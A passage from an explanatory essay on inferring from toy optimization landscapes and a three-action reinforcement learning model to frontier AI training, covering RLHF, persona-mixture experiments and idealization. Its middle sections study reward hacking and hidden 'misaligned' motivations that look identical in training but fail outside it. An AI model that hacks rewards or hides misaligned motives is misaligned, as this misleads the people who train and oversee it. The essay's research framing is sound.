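# Inferring from toy optimization landscapes to the training of frontier AI models

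## Loss surfaces, RLHF and the inference from a toy model

A toy model is a model simple enough to solve or draw that researchers use to reason about a far more complex system, the target. In machine learning the target is usually the training of a large neural network, and the toy is often a hilly surface over two variables with a point moving downhill on it. Much everyday reasoning about AI draws on pictures like this, such as the idea that training can get stuck in a poor valley, or that a small early lead for one behaviour settles which behaviour the finished model has. Philosophers of science have long asked when a conclusion about a simple model transfers to its target, and the same question applies to these pictures of training. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), real loss surfaces are so complex that optimization theory has to work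 with idealized ones, and models that are easier to solve generally describe real training less accurately.

### Descent on a surface with two variables

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) defines it as an average over the examples in that data:

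$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_m(\theta)}{m}$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and ℓ_i measures the error on the i-th of the m examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and ℓ_i is large when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss surface, or loss landscape, is L as a function of θ. Each setting of θ is a location, and the loss is the height there.

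Training moves downhill. The gradient ∇L collects the slopes of the surface in every parameter direction, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps against it, with a step size η that practitioners call the learning rate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

A surface with two variables shows most of the vocabulary at work:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac14 (x^2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$$

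The surface's slopes are x³ − x in the x direction and y in the y direction. Both are zero at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0). A point where the slopes are zero can be a minimum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. To tell which it is, we need the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. On this surface the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 3x² − 1 and 1. At (−1, 0) and (1, 0) the curvatures are 2 and 1, so the surface rises in every direction and both points are minima. At (0, 0) the curvatures are −1 and 1, so the surface falls along x and rises along y, and the point is a saddle. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and the number of negative eigenvalues is called the index of the point, which is 0 at a minimum and 1 at this saddle.

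Gradient descent with small steps ends at (1, 0) from any start with x above zero and at (−1, 0) from any start with x below zero. People describe this as a ball rolling into the nearer of two valleys, but the ball would have to be moving through a thick fluid, because plain gradient descent has no momentum. Adam, the optimizer developers typically use for large language models, does have momentum.

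### The same surface with billions of variables

In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert gives the size of modern language models as billions to trillions of parameters. The definitions above still apply at that size. A gradient is still a list of slopes, and a saddle is still a level point with curvatures of both signs. But we can no longer see the whole surface. A plot can show the loss against at most two parameter directions, so every picture of a real loss landscape is a slice, made by choosing a point θ* and two directions η and δ, then plotting L(θ* + aη + bδ) against a and b. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* cautions that simple plots of this kind may mislead, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that random directions will likely miss the most relevant features.

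Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, worked out how badly random slices miss saddle points. On average, the curvature in a random slice is proportional to the mean of all the curvatures at that point. If upward-curving directions outnumber downward-curving ones, the slice tends to look like a bowl, even though the point is a saddle. In one of their test functions, 1,000 directions curve upwards and somewhat fewer curve downwards, and only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices showed the saddle. They found the same effect in a trained image classifier, DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million parameters. Random slices showed a clean minimum, but a slice along the directions of most extreme curvature showed a saddle. Moving along its downward side cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value, although the loss on test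 images was large there.

A toy surface can be an exact slice of a larger one and still give the wrong prediction. Adding a third variable z to the two-valley surface through the terms −½xz² + ¼z⁴ leaves the plot over x and y unchanged at z = 0. But the curvature along z at (1, 0, 0) is −1, so the right-hand valley floor is now a saddle. A ball there with the slightest displacement in z slides to a lower point near x = 1.22, z = ±1.11, which is not on the two-variable plot.

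Researchers have only recently begun to measure the curvature of large models' loss surfaces. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, report that most studies of sharpness have stopped at around 10 million parameters. They reached 7 billion by using a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spread of curvatures for a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI and found large negative ones. They call this result only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model. They also measured the loss on a public set of Wikipedia text, so the surface they examined may differ from the one the model was trained on. Their firmer result is that, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, an estimate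 that ignored curvature between different layers had a relative error of about 94%. The effect of changing one layer on the slopes in that layer is therefore a poor guide to what happens when all the layers change together. Toy models with a few independent variables omit such interactions.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the reasoning from toy surfaces concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that tunes a language model to score well on a learned measure of what people prefer. The model is a policy, meaning that for each prompt x it defines a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over possible outputs y. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which accompanies the course, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

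1. Developers take a model that predicts web text and train it further on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. People compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any output a score r(x, y). OpenAI used 33,000 prompts here.
3. The policy, which starts as a copy of π_ref, writes outputs to a further set of prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case), and the reward model scores them. A policy gradient method then shifts the parameters so that outputs with better-than-expected scores become more probable.

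The third step climbs this objective, in which D is the set of prompts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[\, r(x,y) \,] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over outputs from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the current policy puts more probability on outputs to which the reference policy gave little. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase reward.

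With the sign reversed, J is a loss surface and can be described in terms of valleys and saddles. It differs from the loss surface of ordinary text prediction in two ways. The training data are sampled from the policy, so the outputs that inform each step change as θ changes. The exact gradient is also infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of ten tokens, so the optimizer has to estimate it from a few samples. Moreover, the height of the surface is only a proxy for what people want. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reward model from a "ground truth" reward that represents what people actually want, and a policy can score higher on the reward model without improving on the ground truth.

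### The inference, premise by premise

People who argue from a toy landscape to a real training run usually show a picture and state a conclusion, but leave the argument's three premises unstated.

1. In the toy, mechanism M produces behaviour B.
2. The target has what M needs.
3. Nothing else in the target blocks or swamps M.

Therefore the target shows B.

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish and needs only algebra or a short simulation. Besides showing that B occurs in the toy model, one has to show that B disappears when M is removed and persists when incidental features change. On the two-valley surface, every ball still ends in the same place if y² is replaced with y⁴, so the exact shape across the valley is incidental. Tilting the surface makes some balls change sides, so the symmetry of the valleys matters. These tests produce a list of the conditions M needs, which here are two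 floors that curve upwards in every direction, a ridge midway between them, small steps and no momentum. If the list omits a condition, even a careful check of premise 2 will not reveal it.

Supporting premise 2 requires measurements of the target. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks are unusually easy to measure, because an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. Such measurements need access to the model and its training data. Outsiders have less access, because the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

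The limited information available shows that the second premise can fail without this being obvious. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that the recipe for GLM-5, a large model from 2026, removes the KL penalty, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. A toy model in which the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point may be mathematically correct, but those models have no such penalty for it to describe. Their policies may still stay near the starting point, because even without a penalty, Lambert notes, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards solutions close to the original policy. A false second premise therefore removes the reason for expecting B but does not show that B will not happen.

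Premise 3 is the hardest, because it concerns everything the toy model leaves out. Lambert gives an example from a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal over many turns. Large-scale training often uses one piece of software to generate outputs and another to compute the updates. Small numerical mismatches between the two mean that the policy generating the outputs differs from the one being updated. In that recipe, instabilities were absent in tasks under five turns and grew once a task ran past ten. Someone drawing a landscape over two variables would not think to include the second piece of software.

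Nobody can list every such factor, so the practical way to support premise 3 is to test it directly on a system as close to the target as possible. Razin and colleagues do this by naming the two main simplifications in their mathematics (some proofs give every possible output its own adjustable score, and all assume exact gradients), then checking the consequences on ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Such a test examines premises 2 and 3 together, so a failure would not show which of them was false. Even after a success, extending the result from 8 billion parameters to the largest models would require further premises. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, suggests that many of the difficulties in research on language models are fundamentally questions about the limits of extrapolation. The circle in his title, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel,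 applies to premise 3 because anyone who knew enough about the target to be sure of the premise might no longer need the toy model.

### Four strengths of conclusion

The amount of this evidence an argument needs depends on its conclusion. "The target shows B" can mean that B is possible, that B is the likely direction, that B occurs above some threshold, or that B has a given size. The two valleys can illustrate all four. Suppose the toy is the symmetric surface and the target is the same surface with an extra term, 0.2x, which adds a tilt that the modeller has not noticed. The tilt moves the valley floors to x = −1.09 and x = 0.88 and the ridge to x = 0.21. The point halfway between the floors is now at −0.10, so a ball that starts between −0.10 and 0.21 is nearer to the right-hand valley floor but rolls into the left-hand valley.

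The claim that a ball *can* roll into the nearer valley requires only that the target have two valleys and that interference be weak in at least one case. One successful trial is enough to establish it. The tilt does not matter unless it exceeds about 0.385, at which point the right-hand valley disappears.

The directional claim is that a ball is more likely to end in a valley if it starts closer to it. This can be true even when other forces act on the ball, as long as they don't reverse the tendency, so we need to know their sign and rough strength over the range of starting points that actually occur. The claim also holds when the surface is tilted. Momentum is a bigger problem, because on the symmetric surface a ball that starts beyond x = 1.41 is higher than the ridge, and with little friction it can roll through the near valley and over the ridge into the far one.

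Locating a threshold requires numbers from the target. In the toy, a ball reaches the right-hand valley if it starts anywhere to the right of the halfway point. In the target, it has to start 0.31 beyond that point. The toy correctly predicts that a threshold exists, because any ridge between two valleys creates one, but it puts the threshold in the wrong place, and only measuring the tilt would correct that.

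A claim about size requires still more information about the target. The toy predicts that 100% of balls end in the nearer valley. In the target, the figure is 84% if the starting points are spread evenly between the two valley floors. If they all lie within 0.1 of the halfway point, evenly on both sides, every ball rolls left and the figure is 50%. Predicting the figure correctly requires knowing the target's tilt, its distribution of starting points and the strength of any random jolts along the way, and the toy contains none of this information.

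## A three-action model of reinforcement learning, worked through

In 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, published a toy model of reinforcement learning with only three actions. Like the two-valley surface, it addresses how much the starting point of training determines where training ends. A few lines of algebra give the answer, so premise 1 is easy to check. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to check, but other researchers have tested a closely related model on language models with up to 27 billion parameters.

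### Probability times advantage

The policy has one adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, for each action. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2} + e^{\theta_3}}$$

Each action has a fixed reward r_i, and training increases the average reward, R̄ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃. This is the RLHF objective with a single prompt, three possible outputs and no KL penalty.

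Raising θ_i slightly increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on reward gives the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i\, p_j\, r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, or how much better its reward is than the policy's current average. The gradient multiplies the advantage by the action's probability, so a rare action gets a small update even if it is excellent.

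Suppose the policy is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and the rewards are (1, 1, 0), so the first two actions succeed and the third fails. The average reward is 0.4, so the successful actions have an advantage of 0.6 and the failing one has an advantage of −0.4. The logit changes are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the policy is about (0.383, 0.113, 0.504). Both successful actions are now more likely, but the first has gone from 3 times as likely as the second to 3.4 times as likely.

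The ratio p₁/p₂ also grows at every later step. Its logarithm is θ₁ − θ₂, which changes at the rate (p₁ − p₂)(1 − R̄). That rate is positive as long as the first action is more likely than the second and the failing action has any probability left. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. It depends on the update rule, since under an alternative rule, the natural gradient, the ratio would stay at 3.

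*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) gives a change of variables that makes the whole path easy to follow. If v_i = e^(−θ_i), then for two actions with equal rewards the difference v₂ − v₁ stays constant during training with very small steps. The logit changes always add up to zero, so the product v₁v₂v₃ stays constant too. In the example, these two facts imply that when the failing action is down to 1%, the first action has 95% and the second, whose early gains were temporary, has only 4%.

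The paper proves that the leader's advantage over its equal keeps growing, but leaves open whether the leader ends up with all the probability. As the failing action's probability approaches zero, v₃ grows without limit. Because the product is fixed, v₁ must then shrink towards zero, while v₂ stays above it by the same fixed amount. The ratio p₁/p₂ equals v₂/v₁, so it grows without limit, and the leader does end up with all the probability.

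### Faithful work against hacking

Geodesic also considers unequal rewards. One action is a faithful attempt at a task, which succeeds 80% of the time and so has an average reward of 0.8. Another is a hack that always gets the reward without doing the task, so its reward is 1. The third action fails and earns nothing. The gradient formula gives these logit changes from three starting policies:

| Start (faithful, hack, fail) | Average reward | Faithful | Hack | Fail |
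|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.180 | +0.062 | +0.082 | −0.144 |
| (0.19, 0.01, 0.80) | 0.162 | +0.121 | +0.008 | −0.130 |
| (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.804 | −0.004 | +0.004 | 0.000 |

If the hack and faithful work start out equally likely, the hack gains faster because its reward is higher. But if the hack starts at 1% and faithful work at 19%, faithful work grows about 14 times as fast. Once failures have almost disappeared, the average reward is slightly above faithful work's 0.8, and the hack starts to replace faithful work.

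The rarer the hack is at the start, the longer this takes. With failures gone, the hack's share h grows at the rate 0.4h²(1 − h)². At a learning rate of 1, it therefore takes about 140 steps to go from 2% to 50%, and about 1,280 to go from 0.2% to 50%. A favourable start delays hacking in this model but never prevents it, because exact gradient ascent in very small steps always ends at the action with the highest reward.

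Real training cannot compute the exact gradient, so Geodesic also simulated an update based on samples. The policy produces a group of G outputs, and each logit changes in proportion to (n_i/G)(r_i − r̄), where n_i is the number of times action i came up and r̄ is the group's average reward. The action's frequency in the group, n_i/G, replaces its probability. A hack with a probability of 1% is absent from about 92% of groups of eight, which leave its logit unchanged. If it comes up once alongside seven failures, its logit rises by 0.109, about 13 times the exact-gradient change in the middle row of the table, and it becomes more likely to come up again.

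Chance can therefore create the early lead that training then amplifies. Geodesic started twenty runs from a policy that gave two equally good actions the same probability, and the runs ended with very different mixtures of actions. Larger groups and a lower learning rate reduced the spread. In the hacking version, some starting points carried a risk of ending in hacking even though the exact gradient leads from them to faithful work over the number of steps simulated.

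### The same model with hidden motivations

A further version replaces the three actions with three "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever internal motivation or reasoning produces the model's behaviour. One pattern mostly fails at the task. The other two, labelled aligned and misaligned, complete it equally often during training, but the misaligned pattern mostly fails at it outside training. Training adjusts the probability of each pattern. The reward depends only on actions, so a pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it produces. The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same effective reward, so this version is equivalent to the first example, and whichever of the two starts out more probable increases its lead.

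One run starts with the aligned pattern at 0.19 and the misaligned one at 0.01, and another starts with these numbers swapped. With exact gradients, their reward curves and the probabilities of every action are identical throughout training, so no measurement of behaviour on the training tasks could tell the runs apart. Outside training, however, one policy mostly does the task and the other mostly does not.

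Geodesic presents these results as intuition pumps and writes that they "definitely aren't proof" that language models show the same effects. Its open questions include whether the results change with more than three actions, with many tasks, or with a policy that is not a softmax. It also proposes experiments that give a language model a trait irrelevant to reward, vary how often the trait appears at the start, and measure how much of it survives training. The toy model shows that a hidden difference can persist and grow under reinforcement learning, and under what conditions, but not whether language models meet those conditions.

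### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues start from the same mathematics. Their idealized policy is a mixture of fixed component policies with softmax weights, so training changes only how often each component appears. They then try to build language models that behave like this.

The researchers put one of two trigger strings, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice science questions. They then fine-tuned a model on 1,500 transcripts written in two personas, Alice and Bob, who each introduce themselves by name. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each persona about half the time. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name used.

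The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose, and its accuracy on B fell to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the trigger string. Four models gave the same pattern, averaged over five runs each:

| Model | Accuracy on A, before and after | Accuracy on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
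| Llama 3.2, 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

If training only selects between Alice and Bob, accuracy on A should roughly double, because the refusals that came from Bob disappear. Three of the four models come close to this. The smallest Gemma does not. The researchers attribute this to always taking the most probable token during evaluation, which exaggerates small imbalances in the original mixture. When they sampled its answers at random in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%. When they trained it on B instead, Bob took over and accuracy on A fell to zero.

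The effect also occurred without the trigger strings. In one variant, Alice answered questions from the original science test and Bob answered questions from a reading-comprehension test. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on that test from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37% to zero.

These experiments test only half of the toy model's mathematics. Alice earns more than Bob on A, so her takeover shows only that training selects the policy with the higher reward. The untested half, which is the one that matters for hidden motivations, is that a small lead grows when policies earn the same reward. Only one experiment in the paper is relevant to it. That experiment labels questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and uses three policies, each of which answers questions up to its cutoff year and refuses later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the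 examples came from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy.

Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. Afterwards, the 2025 policy had 81%, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 policy, so the ratio between them rose from about 3 to at least 4.3. The toy model also predicts an increase. But this is one comparison on a model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuning may not have reproduced the intended 15 to 5 split exactly.

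### Did the fine-tuning install the result?

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the toy's assumptions into the model before testing it. The toy assumes a few distinct policies with adjustable weights, and fine-tuning created exactly those. The choice between them also fits the toy. The name the model writes near the start of its answer determines the persona for the rest, so the model has something close to a single logit for Alice and another for Bob.

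The fine-tuning left reinforcement learning other ways to raise the reward on A, though. It could have taught Bob to answer A questions, or taught the model to answer every question regardless of persona, which would have raised accuracy on B as well. The reward ruled out neither change, and the network has millions or billions of weights that could have been adjusted to produce them. Instead, training changed which persona appeared and barely changed what each persona does. The researchers made premise 2 true by construction, then found that nothing else in these networks blocked the mechanism. That is evidence for premise 3, but only for models built in this way.

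Barzdukas and colleagues largely accept the objection and do not expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. They defend the examples as existence proofs that a model can succeed in training while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse, and as test beds for methods of predicting generalization. They also suggest that the mechanism may apply to natural failures at a more abstract level. The existence proof seems right to me only as a claim about what can happen.

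Evidence from naturally occurring mixtures is more informative about ordinary training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some mathematics problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate at first on the training problems, and the code solutions steadily disappeared during reinforcement learning. They also disappeared on the separate Minerva test set, where code had been more accurate. This resembles Alice's takeover, with a loss on problems outside the training set, but here both methods were already in the model.

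### What three logits leave out

Each action in the toy model has a fixed reward, but a language model can get better at a strategy while it is learning how often to use it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found a case where this seems to matter. They trained models from scratch on several sets of worked mathematics solutions, each with a recognizable format, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models usually settled on a single format, as the toy model would suggest. But a 1-billion-parameter model settled on solutions in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than one of the code formats.

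The three-action model cannot produce that result with exact gradients. An action that is both rarer and worse than the best action always gets a smaller logit change, so it can only fall further behind. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. A model with 150 million parameters, trained on the same data, settled on the code format instead. A toy model with fixed rewards cannot represent this difference, or a new strategy that a language model assembles during training.

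Outputs are also sequences of tokens, and many share their first words, so reinforcing one changes the probability of the others. Barzdukas and colleagues avoided most of this complication by having the model state a name early. A clean mixture was harder to build when they identified the two policies by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on B still selected Chinese reasoning, but accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11% rather than to zero.

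The largest omission is probably that a language model uses the same parameters for every task. In the toy, there is one task, and actions affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to one. Nguyen and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a network. If training reinforces output y to problem x, the log-probability of output y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

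$$\eta \, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x')$$

where A is the advantage. The dot product measures how far the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is negative, learning to solve one problem makes the solution to the other less likely. In their experiments, correct solutions to other problems did become less likely as training went on. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on Minerva rose from 12% to 29% with a single attempt, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67% to 61%.

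Sharing across tasks can also make the starting point matter less than it does in the three-action model. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, has many training environments and lets progress in one carry over to others. It is meant to show when a model will come to reason explicitly about how to get reward, rather than learn a separate habit for each environment. If such reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the habits do, it can prevail even when it is very rare at the start, as long as there are enough environments. The rarer it is, the more environments it needs. This toy model also makes convenient assumptions, such as that skill gained through one kind of reasoning never helps the other. Still, two reasonable toy models give different answers about how much an unfavourable start matters, and only measurements of transfer between real tasks could show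 which is closer to real training.

The largest relevant experiment found no lasting effect of the starting point on most of its tests. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly. They then trained the copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, partly by reinforcement learning. The copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests of conversation and of work as an agent, the copies trained on good and bad examples did not differ consistently, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

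This does not refute the three-action model, which covers only behaviour that comes up in training. A mathematics problem gives a model little chance to sabotage its oversight, so training produces no samples of that behaviour for the gradient to strengthen or weaken. Any change in that behaviour has to come through shared parameters, which the three-action model leaves out.

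## Idealization: two ways of making a neural network linear

Every toy model leaves something out, as the three-action model leaves out shared parameters, so we need a way to tell which omissions invalidate a conclusion. Philosophers of science treat this as a problem about idealization, which Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Neural networks are a good test of their answers because theorists have two ways of making a network linear, and therefore solvable. They can make its output linear in the data or linear in the parameters, and the two methods give wrong answers to different questions.

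### Temporary and permanent distortions

Weisberg calls an idealization Galilean if a modeller introduces it to make a calculation possible and expects to correct it later. Galileo, for example, studied falling bodies as if there were no air resistance. A minimalist idealization, by contrast, keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. Modellers don't plan to restore the others, and the idealization can be permanent. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, point out that a Galilean idealization is no longer justified once better mathematics or faster computers make it unnecessary.

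The two kinds also support different conclusions. A Galilean idealization entitles us to treat a result as roughly right, with an error that someone could in principle work out. A minimalist one makes the stronger claim that the missing factors would not have changed the result at all. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, argues that the false assumptions in such a model are useful in themselves, because they flag what is irrelevant. The ideal gas model gives molecules no size, so they never collide, and this tells the reader that collisions play no part in explaining Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a dilute gas rises as its volume shrinks. (Whether irrelevance can itself explain a pattern is a separate dispute.)

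*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common test of whether an omission is harmless, which is to replace the false assumption with a correct one and see whether the predictions change much. Critics object that this requires a complete and accurate model of the target, which scientists never have. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that a partial correction is enough. Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Sommerfeld added relativistic motion but still treated the proton as having no structure. Even so, his model predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum, and it agreed with Bohr's wherever the electron moves slowly compared with light. The comparison justified Bohr's simplification for slow electrons and showed roughly where it stops being accurate.

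*Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises a deeper objection. It argues that a model's assumptions interact so thoroughly that the model cannot be divided into an accurate core and harmless false parts. If so, minimalists have no core to isolate. With neural networks, we can check this case by case by changing one assumption and training the network again.

### Dropping the nonlinearity in the data

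An ordinary network alternates between two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. A deep linear network leaves out the second operation:

$$f(x;\theta) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$$

Such a network can compute nothing that a single matrix could not. But its weights multiply one another, so its training is still nonlinear.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. Its output is ux, where u = w₁w₂, and it has to learn the value s. Take the loss to be ½(s − w₁w₂)² and let the steps of gradient descent become very small, so that training is a continuous flow. Each weight then changes at a rate that depends on the other:

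$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-u), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-u)$$

By the product rule, u changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both u and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

This is the equation for S-shaped growth. Progress is slow while u is small, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. It then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. From a starting value u₀, the network is halfway to s at time

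$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

With u₀ = 0.001, u takes 3.5 units of time to get halfway to s = 1, but 23 to get halfway to s = 0.1. With only one layer, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and a weight starting at zero would get halfway to s in 0.69 units, whatever s is. So the advantage of strong patterns comes from multiplying layers together.

Saxe and colleagues' *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that a deep linear network with many neurons can split into independent copies of this small problem. This requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that line up with the patterns in the data. Each copy learns one pattern, or mode, from the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The strength of the mode, s, is a singular value of that matrix.

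Suppose a network has to learn that canaries move and fly, and that salmon move and swim, with a separate input for each animal. The matrix mapping animals to these properties has two modes. The stronger (s = √3) is the average of the two animals, and the weaker (s = 1) is the contrast between flying and swimming. If both modes start at 0.001, the network is halfway through learning the average at time 2.2 and the contrast at time 3.5. At time 2.8, it has learned 90% of the average but only 21% of the contrast, so its output for either animal is close to "moves, half flies, half swims".

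To test whether the same order appears in networks with nonlinear functions, Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with a three-layer network that used tanh, an S-shaped function, and tracked seven modes through training. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the resemblance as close. The special starting weights also mattered little, because the solutions were excellent approximations to training from small random weights. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also model some training methods that do not descend any single loss surface. Simon and colleagues cite a looser finding that nonlinear networks in general often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

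The order has at least one known exception. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) confirms that it extends to deep nonlinear networks under ordinary training, but finds different dynamics in a network already trained to solve new regression problems from little data. A language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt is arguably closer to the second network, so I would not apply the result to that kind of learning without a separate test.

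The shape of tanh explains some of this success. For small inputs, it is almost a straight line: tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, but tanh(1) is only 0.76. A tanh network with small weights is therefore nearly linear at the beginning of training, and we can calculate how the error grows with the weights. Luo and Chua would call this a Galilean idealization with a regime of validity. The argument does not work for ReLU, a popular function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. ReLU has the same kink at every scale, so small weights do not make it any more linear, and only experiments can show whether leaving out the nonlinearity is harmless.

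For other questions, leaving out the nonlinearity makes the model unusable. Suppose a network has two inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The output is uncorrelated with either input, so s is zero. The equation becomes du/dt = −2u², and the network unlearns whatever it started with. A network with nonlinear neurons can learn this rule. Deep linear networks are therefore informative about the order in which a network learns patterns that show up as correlations, but not about which patterns it can learn. I don't think the holistic objection threatens their use for studying that order, because we can change the parts separately and find that the order disappears when we remove a layer but remains when we add tanh.

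### Dropping the nonlinearity in the parameters

The other approach keeps the network's nonlinear response to data, and replaces its dependence on the parameters with a straight-line approximation around their starting values θ₀:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Training this model is linear regression on a fixed set of features, namely the gradients at the start. Its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel:

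$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The kernel measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output for x. (The dot product Nguyen and colleagues used to explain interference between mathematics problems is the same kind of quantity, calculated for log-probabilities.) If the kernel is constant and the loss is squared error, theorists can solve for the function the network ends up with. Simon and colleagues report that this solution accurately predicts test performance for networks in this regime.

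The two-weight network shows what this assumption costs. The gradient of w₁w₂ is (w₂, w₁), so the kernel is w₁² + w₂², or 2u. Linearizing in the parameters fixes it at its initial value:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u_0(s-u)$$

In the linearized network, every pattern progresses at the same rate, so strong patterns are no longer learned first. The network also takes about 346 units of time to get from u₀ = 0.001 halfway to s = 1, a hundred times longer than the original, because its kernel stays fixed while the true kernel grows a thousandfold during training.

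Theorists nevertheless took the approximation seriously, because in very wide networks it can become exact. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\varphi(w_i x)$$

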